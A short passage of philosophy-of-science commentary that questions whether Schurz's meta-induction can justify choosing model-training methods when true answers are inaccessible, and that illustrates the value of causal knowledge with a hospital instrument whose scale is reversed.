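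They propose using meta-induction to choose between ways of training a model, based on how often the conditions each one needs have held in the past. They conclude that when the true answers are out of reach, the choice is optimal only relative to what people can observe now. This seems a large change to Schurz's justification, though they call it slight, because his guarantee covers the same sequence that the meta-inducer is predicting. A record from accessible cases is evidence about an inaccessible one only if the two are alike in the relevant respects, and assuming that they are is an inductive generalisation. Trying to check this assumption may lead to Steel's circle.

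Causal knowledge is most useful at this point. If the hospital replaced the instrument that measures the symptom, a technician might discover, before any patient's outcome was known, that the new one has a reversed scale. She could add a method that corrects the scale, but its weight would not rise without outcomes. To benefit from what she knows, the hospital would have to override the rule and switch to that method.
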